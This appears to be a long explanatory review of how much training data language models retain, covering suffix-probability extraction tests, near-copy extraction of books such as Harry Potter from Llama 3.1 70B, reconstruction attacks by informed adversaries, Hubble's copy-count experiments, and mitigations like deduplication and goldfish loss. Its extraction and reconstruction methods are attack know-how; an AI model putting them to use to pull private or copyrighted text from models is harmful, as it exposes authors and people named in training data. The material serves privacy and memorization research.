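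An attacker may not need all the other documents. Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022), in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, construct a learning algorithm that outputs a division of all possible examples into groups of equal size. One group is the training set and the others are random. The output is statistically independent of each individual training example, because nothing marks which group is the training set. But anyone who knows that one example was in the training set can look up its group and recover the rest.

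Ordinary training can leave enough information in a simple model for an attacker who has every record but one to recover the missing record. In models such as linear and logistic regression, training stops where the pulls of all the records on the parameters cancel out. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) uses this fact. The attacker adds up the pulls of the known records, and the missing record's pull must be the exact opposite of that total. For a broad class of these models, the attacker can then solve for the record exactly, whether or not the model overfits its data.

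Neural networks don't allow such a direct solution, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to do the reconstruction. They first trained thousands of small classifiers, each on the same fixed set of images plus a different extra image. The second network learned to reconstruct the extra image from a classifier's weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, its reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0291 for guessing the most similar image already available to the attacker.

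The attack also worked when the fixed set contained 50,000 images. A classifier of the size the paper describes, about 55,000 parameters, has room for only about 35 bits per image at 32 bits per parameter. That low average doesn't protect any image from an attacker who has the other 50,000. But the attack depends on knowing the network's random initial weights. Without them, the error rose to 0.0931, well above that of the simple guess.

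The same problem affects the cleanest reference model for an audit, one trained on everything except the document being audited. In the bitwise-sum example, that model would hold the sum of the other documents, and comparing it with the trained model would reveal the missing document in full. Retention measured this way can add up to more than capacity across documents. The averaging bound doesn't rule this out, because its proof requires a single reference model that doesn't depend on the documents.

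### What happens as real text outgrows capacity

Morris and colleagues also measured retention on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They cut the text into sequences of 64 tokens, removed the 1 to 2 percent that were now duplicates, and trained networks of several sizes on increasingly large samples. As the dataset grew, the networks retained less information about the average sequence. The total information retained, measured against a stronger "oracle" model, rose as the networks filled up and then fell.

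The paper suggests that a full network replaces details of individual sequences with patterns that are useful for many of them. This may be right, but the choice of reference model could also make the estimated total fall. When a small network predicts a sequence less well than the reference model does, the estimate for that sequence is zero, even if the network retains something about it. As the dataset grows, this happens for more sequences, and whatever the network retains about them is left out of the total. The paper's appendix also describes the total for text as constant near capacity, with each sequence getting a smaller share. The evidence for a smaller share per sequence is therefore stronger than the evidence for a smaller total.

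The experiments also bear on double descent, in which a network's error on unseen data falls, rises and then falls again. Researchers usually see it when they increase the number of parameters, but Morris and colleagues kept the network fixed and increased the data. Predictions of unseen text got worse as the information in the dataset approached the network's capacity, and improved rapidly once the information exceeded it, at roughly 100,000 sequences. One theory they offer is that a network without room to store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, and so learns general patterns. The timing fits this theory but doesn't prove that running out of room causes the improvement.

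*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found a similar transition in another family of models, which restore corrupted sequences. As the training data grew, the models got worse at restoring training sequences and better at restoring unseen ones, until they restored both about equally well.

Large language models may never pass through the middle stretch where test performance worsens. If Morris and colleagues trained on text for as long as on random strings, their networks were trained on each sequence in a 100,000-sequence dataset about 20,000 times, far more often than a large model is trained on most web pages. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early prevent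 it. The Llama model is also far beyond the transition. At 3 bits per token, its training data contains about 45 trillion bits, more than 1,500 times its estimated capacity.

A network trained on more text than it can store still retains some pieces better than others. Morris and colleagues found that random strings all compressed about equally well after training, whereas pieces of real text varied widely. One network with 20 million parameters, trained past its capacity on about 260,000 sequences with no duplicates, could recite an entire Japanese training sequence from its first token.

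## How much of a single document can be extracted from a trained model?

The plainest evidence that a network has retained a passage is that it outputs the passage. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted artificial secrets, called canaries, in training text and measured how much more probability the trained model gave them than similar strings it had never seen. In 2021, Carlini and others got GPT-2 to output hundreds of passages of its training data word for word, some of them rare or sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

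By 2023, Carlini's group had a standard test in which they gave a model 50 to 500 tokens from a training document and counted the passage as extracted if the model continued with exactly the next 50 tokens. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed the same year that an attacker doesn't need the document. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), Nasr's group prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and looked for outputs that shared at least 50 tokens with the training data.

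### The probability of the next 50 tokens

The standard test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token, so one wrong token can spoil the match. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage but then diverged, because the correct 37th token was only the second most probable. With that token in place, every later token in the passage would have been the most probable one. When the model instead picked each token at random from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage exactly.

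Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability itself. They take 100 consecutive tokens from a training document and split them into a prefix of 50 and a suffix of 50. The suffix probability is the chance that the model, given the prefix, continues with the exact suffix:

p = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99).

Nobody has to generate any text to compute this. The model processes all 100 tokens once, and its output includes the probability of each. The number of attempts n needed for a chance P of seeing the suffix at least once is then

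n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p).

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a 50-token suffix as extracted if the model generates it with a probability of at least 0.1 percent. At exactly 0.1 percent, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. Even to reach this threshold, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average.

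### From probability to bits

A suffix at the 0.1 percent threshold has a code length of −log₂ 0.001, or about 10 bits. A reference model that needs 3 bits per token would use 150 bits for the same 50-token suffix, so the network retains about 140 bits about it. If the suffix's probability were 50 percent, its code length would be 1 bit and the network would retain 149 bits. An attacker would then see the suffix 500 times as often, but the network would retain only about 9 more bits about it.

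The conversion is inexact because the probabilities come from truncated sampling. Cooper and colleagues allow only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and scale up their probabilities so that they add to 1. If those 40 tokens hold 99 percent of the original probability at every step, the scaling underestimates the bits needed to encode a 50-token suffix by about 0.7. The error can be much larger in the other direction. If one correct token ranks 41st or lower, the whole suffix gets a probability of zero, even though encoding that token with the model's full distribution might take only 10 or 15 bits.

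The 140 bits also cover only the suffix. The network may retain the prefix too, but the test cannot measure this because it supplies the prefix as input.

### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues used suffix probability to map entire books. They took a 100-token window at the start of a book, computed its suffix probability, then repeated this every 10 characters to the end. This produces about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

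They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. Books3 is a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta, among others, used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

When tested with 50-token prefixes, most of the models appeared to have memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but the exceptions were extreme. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The results for the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, show how much memorization depends on both the book and the model.

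| Model | *Harry Potter*, suffixes at 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, suffixes at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, suffixes at 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% of the book | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Larger models generally memorized more, and newer Llama models usually memorized more than older ones of similar size.

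Cooper and colleagues tested the method for false positives by running it on text that a model had not seen. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole in-copyright books, reached the threshold in only four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations such as verses from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after training had ended. In one of these books, leaving aside the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix reached a probability of even 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the threshold. Prefixes of up to 800 tokens made no difference.

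Tests that extract a book in 50-token suffixes give the model the book's actual text before each suffix. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B could produce a whole book from its own output, Cooper and colleagues started it with only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and when it did, they supplied the next chapter heading. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting.

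This gives a lower bound on how much the network retains about a whole document. A book of 100,000 tokens takes about 300,000 bits to encode under the reference model. Someone who has the network needs only the opening words, the chapter headings and a list of corrections to reconstruct the book. If 0.8 percent of its roughly 74,000 words need correcting, and each correction takes about 30 bits to locate and replace the word, the list takes about 18,000 bits. The network would then hold more than 90 percent of the information in the book.

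*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two in-copyright novels almost word for word from one of four deployed commercial models.

### Near-copies

Requiring an exact match rules out a copy with even one misplaced comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts any continuation within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The extraction probability is then the sum of the probabilities of all such continuations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, over a trillion versions of a 50-token suffix lie within just two replacements, which is too many to add up. Estimating the sum by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples for a single passage.

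The method builds continuations one token at a time, keeping only the 20 most probable at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the near-copies among the results. The total is a lower bound because the search can miss near-copies but never counts false ones. It takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the older model Llama 1 13B had a 14 percent chance of producing the exact suffix and at least a 72 percent chance of producing the suffix or a near-copy.

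Greedy decoding extracted 0.61 percent of 10,000 Wikipedia passages verbatim from OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been trained on them. Measuring the probability of the exact suffix instead raised the rate to 1.42 percent, and also counting near-copies raised it to 2.57 percent. The rate stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after training.

Counting near-copies added 76 passages from *The Great Gatsby* for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact suffix had zero probability under truncated sampling. The near-copies often differed from the exact text by as little as the spacing around a dash.

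A near-copy still gives a lower bound on how much the network retains about the exact text, after subtracting the bits needed to correct it. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of producing one particular version of a 50-token suffix with a single wrong token. Specifying that version takes 1 bit. Identifying the wrong token takes about 6 more bits, and choosing its replacement from 32,000 tokens takes about 15. The exact suffix then takes about 22 bits to specify instead of 150, so the network retains about 128 bits.

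### Could the model have produced the text anyway?

Morris and colleagues doubt that output alone proves memorization. The right prompt can make a model produce almost any string, and a capable model can sometimes predict text that was not in its training data.

Steering is possible because a prompt can itself carry information. A free choice of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 150 bits, as many as it takes to encode the whole 50-token suffix under the reference model. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a published method that searches for a prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, it succeeded equally on a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on one that the basketball player Jalen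 Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Suffix probability largely avoids this problem because the prompt is the text that comes before the suffix, and nobody adjusts it to produce the answer.

Prediction is harder to rule out. In the retraining experiment of *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of the passages from the training data, and the new model still completed about 40 percent of them. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 percent. As the filtering became stricter, the passages the model still completed were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They picked a few of the still-completed passages at random, searched the training data for near-copies, and found them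 in every case.

They also showed that a model can learn a text from damaged copies alone. They created up to 2,000 versions of a recent text of about 250 tokens, each with about half the tokens replaced at random. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original.

A lower bound on what the network retains about a text still holds when the training data contains near-copies, because the information reached the network through training either way. But near-copies make it harder to claim that the information came from one particular document. An auditor who extracts a patient's letter has shown that the network holds the letter's contents, but the network may have learned them from a forwarded copy instead of the hospital's file.

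Roman numerals are another matter, since a model can work them out without retaining anything about the passage. A good reference model would subtract them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues achieve something similar with a matched comparison, in which they run the same test on similar passages that the model cannot have seen. With N unseen passages, they compute for each candidate

(1 + number of unseen passages with at least the candidate's suffix probability) / (N + 1).

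The test flags a passage as memorized only if this fraction is no higher than a limit fixed in advance. With a limit of 1 percent, the test has at most a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging a passage the model never saw, provided the unseen passages are comparable to it.

One test of OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from pages written after training. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.02 percent. The 0.02 percent was a single passage, whose text had probably appeared elsewhere in the training data.

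*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any run of five matching words from anywhere in the book, pooled over 100 attempts for every excerpt. The usual minimum for a claim of extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which could leak the book's wording. Cooper, who helped develop the suffix-probability method, accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are real extractions. Nobody can tell how much of the rest is memorization without a test on books the models have not seen.

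Unseen text also provides a check on the estimate of 140 retained bits. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations from older works and looked for the most probable suffix in each later book. None had a probability above 10⁻²¹ under Llama 3.1 70B, so each would take at least 70 bits to encode. Even if a memorized suffix were naturally as predictable as the most predictable one in these unseen books, a model that encodes it in 10 bits would still have retained about 60 bits about it. A later book by the same author is an imperfect match for the earlier one, which limits the comparison.

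### What models reproduce in ordinary use

Extraction tests are designed to make a model reproduce its training data. Barmina and colleagues measured how often models reproduce it when no one is trying to extract it. They tested three models whose full training data is public, including OLMo 3 32B, a successor to OLMo 2. They generated about 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and searched the training data for every one. The table gives the range of results across models and datasets.

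| Prompt | Outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence resembling the training data but absent from it | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

OLMo 3 had the highest figure. Without a prompt, the models mostly reproduced text that occurs many times in the training data, such as licenses and templates. Of 100 such OLMo 3 outputs that Barmina and colleagues examined, 72 were coding exercises or other code. But when they counted only text that occurs once in the training data, one of the smaller models still reproduced 50 tokens or more in 6.6 percent of its unprompted outputs.

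We can learn little about any single document from these rates. Even when the prompt was the start of a training document, only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs continued with the next 50 tokens of that document. Most of the long matches came from other documents. The models were also base models, which have not been further trained into chat assistants, and the prompts were not real users' requests, so the rates for a deployed assistant could be higher or lower.

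OLMo 3 32B is far smaller than the largest current models, for which direct measurements of suffix probability are scarce because the method requires the model's probability for every token. Researchers have extended the method to diffusion language models, a newer type that starts with a text in which some tokens are hidden and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Luo and colleagues show that filling in fewer tokens per step generally makes an exact copy of a training passage more likely. They prove this for a fixed order, assuming that revealing more of the correct text never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. In their tests, diffusion models leaked less personal information than ordinary language models given the same prefixes.

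### Why a failed extraction sets no ceiling

Extraction at the 0.1 percent threshold detects only passages that the network holds almost completely. Suppose a network retains 100 of a suffix's 150 bits. Because the other 50 bits are missing, the model generates the suffix with a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. An auditor would practically never see it in the output, even though the network holds two-thirds of the information.

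Real books contain many such passages. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that 68.5 percent of the text lay in suffixes more probable under Llama 3.1 70B than anything in the unseen comparison book, but only 12.3 percent lay in suffixes that an attacker could expect to see within 100,000 attempts. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

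Extraction that fails with one prompt can also succeed with another. With 50-token prefixes, the 2025 book study could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B. With 800-token prefixes, it could extract nearly 80 percent from the same model. An auditor who tested only 50-token prefixes would have missed most of the text the model had memorized.

Placing text before the prefix, even unrelated text, can change whether a passage is extractable. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 random passages of web text and measured the probability of a 32-token suffix under three chat models, given the prefix alone, the prefix preceded by a related document, and the prefix preceded by an unrelated one. They counted a suffix as extractable if its negative log-probability was below about 23 bits. Adding a document more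 often stopped a passage from being extractable than made it extractable, which fits earlier findings that supplying a model with documents reduces leaks. But for every model, some passages became extractable only when another document came first, and a test with the prefix alone would have missed them. Nearly all the changes were in passages already close to the threshold, and the added document had less effect when the prefix was longer.

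## What decides how much of a particular document stays?

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *1984* but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained it on both. The two books differ in many ways, including how many copies are online, how often people quote them and how predictable their prose is, so tests on the finished model can't show which differences matter. To separate these causes, researchers have to decide at random which texts go into the training data and how often. *Hubble* did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

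### Counting copies

For each model size, the team trained two models on 100 billion tokens of English web text and two on 500 billion. In each pair, the standard model was trained on the web text alone, and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted between documents. These passages included 1,000-character excerpts from old books, invented biographies and questions from standard tests. The team randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed 7,540 web documents that already contained matching text so that these counts would be accurate. The standard model is a nearly ideal reference model for the passages because it was trained on the same web text without them.

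One measurement, the membership score, is the chance that a model assigns a higher average probability per token to an inserted passage than to a similar passage it never saw. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the scores for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column shows the standard 8B model, a control that never saw any of the passages.

| Copies | 8B, books | 8B, biographies | 1B, books | 1B, biographies | Control, books |
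|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The control scores should all be 0.5, so differences of up to about 0.05 may be chance. Beyond that margin, the score rises steeply with the number of copies. The score measures how easy a passage is to detect and cannot go above 1, so the number of retained bits may keep growing after the score stops rising.

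A model must train on more copies of a document to recite it than to give it a measurably higher probability. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens gave measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages inserted 4 times, but it began to reproduce passages word for word only at 16 copies. At 16 copies, it could also supply a missing detail from a biography almost every time when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

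### Larger models and larger corpora

On book passages, the smaller model needed about four times as many copies as the larger one to reach the same score (64 instead of 16). The number of layers mattered less than model size. Among three 1B models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, the deepest memorized only slightly more than the others.

With the same passages and the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens retained less on nearly every test than models trained on 100 billion, an effect *Hubble* calls dilution. This fits the averaging argument, because at 3.6 bits per parameter the 8B model's capacity falls from about 290 bits per 1,000 training tokens to 58. But the copies are also further apart in the larger corpus, so the model has more time to forget a passage between them. A passage with 256 copies comes up about every 2 billion tokens, compared with every 390 million in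 the smaller corpus. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Adding training text dilutes a document if the number of copies stays fixed, but a developer who collects more of the web also collects more copies of a popular book. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on far more text than the similarly sized Llama 1 65B, yet it had memorized much more of *Harry Potter*.

### Early and late in training

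In six further runs with 1B models and 100 billion tokens, the team inserted the passages during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization on their tests. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on the same copies spread throughout training. Checkpoints showed that the probability the model assigned to a passage with 256 copies rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked after the last one and then declined.

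Putting all the copies in one quarter of training also brings them closer together, which might strengthen memorization. That can't explain the difference between early and late insertion, since the copies were equally close together in both runs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, is harder to rule out. Late passages had less training after them, and that training also changed the weights less because the learning rate fell tenfold over the run.

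*Hubble* describes its results as lower bounds, so the models may retain more of the early passages than these tests can detect.

A network retains more of its training text when later training includes some of the original data. Barmina and colleagues compared Comma, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with a version that other developers had trained on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds from a Danish collection and one-third from Comma's original data. Given the opening of an original training document, Comma produced at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text in 13.6 percent of outputs, and the further-trained version did so in 11.4 percent. This is a mild test of forgetting because the extra training was only 1.5 percent as long as Comma's own.

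### What one exposure leaves

A document that appears once in training contributes to a single update of the weights, along with everything else in the same batch. In the *Hubble* runs, a batch held about 2.1 million tokens, so a 1,000-character passage of around 200 tokens would make up about one ten-thousandth of the batch.

The 8B model still kept a trace of documents inserted once, which showed up in a more sensitive membership test that focuses on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The test scored 0.57 for biographies and 0.58 for test questions, compared with 0.50 and 0.51 for the control model. If the scores of individual biographies follow a bell curve, 0.57 means that one exposure shifted a typical biography's score by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That shift is detectable in an average over a thousand biographies, but it is too small to tell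 whether the model was trained on a particular one. The 1B model scored between 0.51 and 0.52, close to chance. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question and its answer also raised accuracy on three of the inserted tests.

These figures describe what remained at the end of training. The single copies appeared at random times, so on average half of the training came afterward. A model probably retains more of a passage seen in the last few steps. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured forgetting directly by inserting descriptions of invented facts into the training of OLMo models. The probability the models assigned to a fact jumped after each exposure and then declined along a power law, quickly at first and more slowly later.

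Some passages that occur only once in the training data can still be extracted. Barmina and colleagues prompted models with the start of training documents and grouped the outputs by how often each document's first 100 tokens occurred in the training data. When those tokens occurred once, between 0.2 and 0.9 percent of outputs continued with the correct next 50 tokens. The rate was 0.9 percent for Comma, or about 84 of 9,380 outputs, and 0.2 percent for OLMo 3, which had only about two correct outputs. In the earlier test of OLMo 2, the comparable rate for text the model had never seen was 0.02 percent, so ordinary prediction probably doesn't explain all of Comma's successes, though near-copies elsewhere in the training data might.

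Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, looked at single occurrences in another way, by changing the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. They mixed the usual loss with a sharpened version:

loss = (1 − α) × usual loss + α × sharpened loss.

The sharpened version multiplies the network's raw scores by ten before turning them into probabilities, which pushes the model toward near-certainty on its training text. As α rose from 0 to 0.6, the average prediction error on passages that occurred exactly once fell from 3.42 to 2.94. This suggests that a model can be trained to learn more from a single exposure. It doesn't show how much a model retains from ordinary training, because the test had no matching set of unseen passages for comparison.

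### Why copy counts are too low

*Hubble* reports a problem with uncounted copies in its own experiment. One of its inserted tests, ELLie, consists of short language puzzles, and several puzzles can share a first sentence. The random draw put some related puzzles in the 16-copy group and others in the zero-copy group. The standard models scored close to zero on the test, while the models trained with inserted text got more than half of the zero-copy puzzles right. The puzzles had passed a check for duplicates, and *Hubble* concludes that the test was useless for studying dilution.

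Paraphrased copies also count. In another run, the team replaced the repeated biographies with paraphrases, so that a search for exact copies would have found at most one of each. Given a biography with one detail missing and a list of candidates, the 8B model chose correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high copy counts. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to retrieve from a new prompt, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their own invented biographies. But the effect doesn't extend to every kind of text, since both sizes of model did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions after training on paraphrases of them.

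Exact repetition is more common than it may seem. Of the 1,000 passages that Barmina and colleagues took from OLMo 3's training data, only 86 occurred once. Many copies of repeated text in that data are in nearly identical documents.

Developers also repeat text on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages that repeats the data for smaller languages up to about 2.4 times, so a Latvian web page that appears once in the collection counts more than twice in training. The model also trains on 71 billion tokens of sentences paired with their translations. A filter that compares strings of words cannot recognize a translation as a copy. A translation can hardly reinforce the exact wording of the original, but it may reinforce the facts, as a paraphrase does, though it is unclear how strongly.

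### The document itself

Whether text made of common words looks easier to memorize depends on the baseline. Zhang and Emami sorted training passages by how common their words were and measured the error on a 16-token continuation. With the usual loss, the error was 32.4 for the passages with the most common words and 36.8 for those with the rarest. Setting α to 0.8, which puts stronger pressure on the model to memorize, lowered these errors to 27.2 and 29.7. They conclude that frequent text is easier to memorize because its error is always lower. But the error fell by 7.1 for the rare passages and 5.2 for the common ones, so unusual text gained more when measured by subtraction. Unusual text also has more bits to memorize, because a reference model can predict less of it.

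A model can retain some details of a document and not others. The *Hubble* biographies ended with a random identifier that the models couldn't infer from general knowledge. They could produce it when the prompt contained all the preceding text, but never from the person's name alone. They could reconstruct email addresses from every kind of prompt. Occupations, which are ordinary words, were among the hardest details to recover.

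Length affects the total saving more than it affects the saving per token. A saving of 0.1 bits per token is 20 bits over a 200-token passage and 10,000 bits over a 100,000-token book. The saving also varies within a text. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 4,096-token book excerpts repeated up to 128 times, and found that the openings were much easier to extract than passages chosen at random from the excerpts.

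Models appear to memorize popular texts better mostly because the training set contains more copies of them. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measured how well models predict the next word of texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which nearly every large training set contains, often many times. Larger models did so much better that their accuracy could be used to estimate their size. *Hubble* compared passages from popular and obscure books while controlling the number of copies. The 1B model showed no noticeable difference in memorization and the 8B model only a slight one, although the researchers had expected the popular passages to be memorized better because the web contains more discussion of those books.

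### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning combines most of the conditions that favor retention. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each, going through them three times. At 3 bits per token, the letters contain 15 million bits, about one two-thousandth of the model's estimated capacity. Each letter is repeated after roughly 5 million tokens instead of hundreds of millions, and there is little or no later training to weaken what the model has retained.

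Measurements support this. Shilov and colleagues measured a membership score of 0.90 after fine-tuning a model on ten copies of a passage. The 1B model in the table, which is similar in size, needed more than 64 copies of a book passage in pretraining to reach that score. The passages and tests differed, so the comparison is rough. In a more extreme case, reported in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. The model could then reproduce 84 of them word for word.

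An average retention budget calculated from the pretraining data is almost useless for estimating how much a network retains of the records used in fine-tuning, so an auditor needs to know at which stage of training a sensitive document was introduced.

### Reducing retention

Removing duplicates is the most established way to reduce memorization. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorized passages about ten times less often. The randomized counts suggest a reason, since reducing a book passage from 64 copies to one lowers the 8B model's membership score from nearly perfect to nearly chance. But the filter has to find the copies, and it doesn't help with text that occurs only once, such as the single-copy passages that Comma recited. Removing near-duplicates also takes a lot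 of computation. Bergmanis and colleagues ran a tool for it on most of their languages, but they had too much English text to do the same there and relied on whatever filtering the original collectors had done.

*Hubble* recommends two further measures, diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. Both reduced memorization in the paper's runs. Placing data early requires the developer to know which documents are sensitive, and neither measure helps with data added later in fine-tuning.

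Another approach is to change the loss. *Memory Dial* does this to increase memorization rather than reduce it, but it shows that the loss can affect retention with little effect on anything else. When the loss parameter α rose from 0 to 0.6, GPT-2's accuracy on science questions it had trained on rose from 63.5 to 73.2 percent, while its accuracy on unseen questions rose only from 63.2 to 64.8 percent.

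Fill-in-the-middle training, which developers use to teach models to complete gaps in code and text, cuts a document at random into three pieces and moves the middle one to the end, so each repetition has a different arrangement. Von Arx and Dieudonné trained matched models with and without it. They tested 32-token passages with 100-token prefixes, using the same 0.1 percent threshold as the 2025 book study. By this measure, the ordinary model had memorized 3,279 passages and the fill-in-the-middle model 2,230, about a third fewer. But the fill-in-the-middle model did better on short passages with many repetitions, and it more often recovered passages in part.

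Hans and colleagues designed their "goldfish loss" to prevent recitation. It leaves out about one token in four when calculating the loss, choosing the same tokens each time a passage recurs. The model is never trained to predict those tokens in that passage, so its output tends to depart from the passage when it reaches one. With this loss, the model trained 100 times on the Wikipedia articles recited none of them.

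That result shows limited recitation, but not how many bits the model retains. The model still trains on three-quarters of the tokens in every article, and Hans and colleagues found that it reproduced longer fragments than a model that had never seen the articles. If it learned those tokens perfectly but still needed 3 bits to encode each of the others, it would hold about 1,500 of the article's 2,000 tokens, or 4,500 of its 6,000 bits. Like deduplication, the goldfish loss reduces how much models typically leak but doesn't prove a maximum for any document. Proving one takes a different method, such as adding noise during training.

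## How much does one document change a model?

The most direct way to find out how a document changed a model is to train the model once with the document and once without it, then compare the results. This comparison answers only one of the four questions that the word "memorized" can raise, which is whether the document changed the model.

The comparison is difficult because two training runs on the same data also produce different models. Each run usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, and the resulting differences can be much larger than the effect of a single document. Researchers therefore average over many runs.

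### Training with and without a document

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this effect for image classifiers. They define the memorization of a labeled image as

memorization = P(correct label | trained with the image) − P(correct label | trained without it),

where the probabilities cover the randomness of training. Measuring this directly to within about 0.1 would take on the order of 100 runs for each image, or 5 million runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70 percent of the images. Any given image was then in the training data of about 70 percent of the models and missing from the rest, so the same models could measure every image at once. They trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet.

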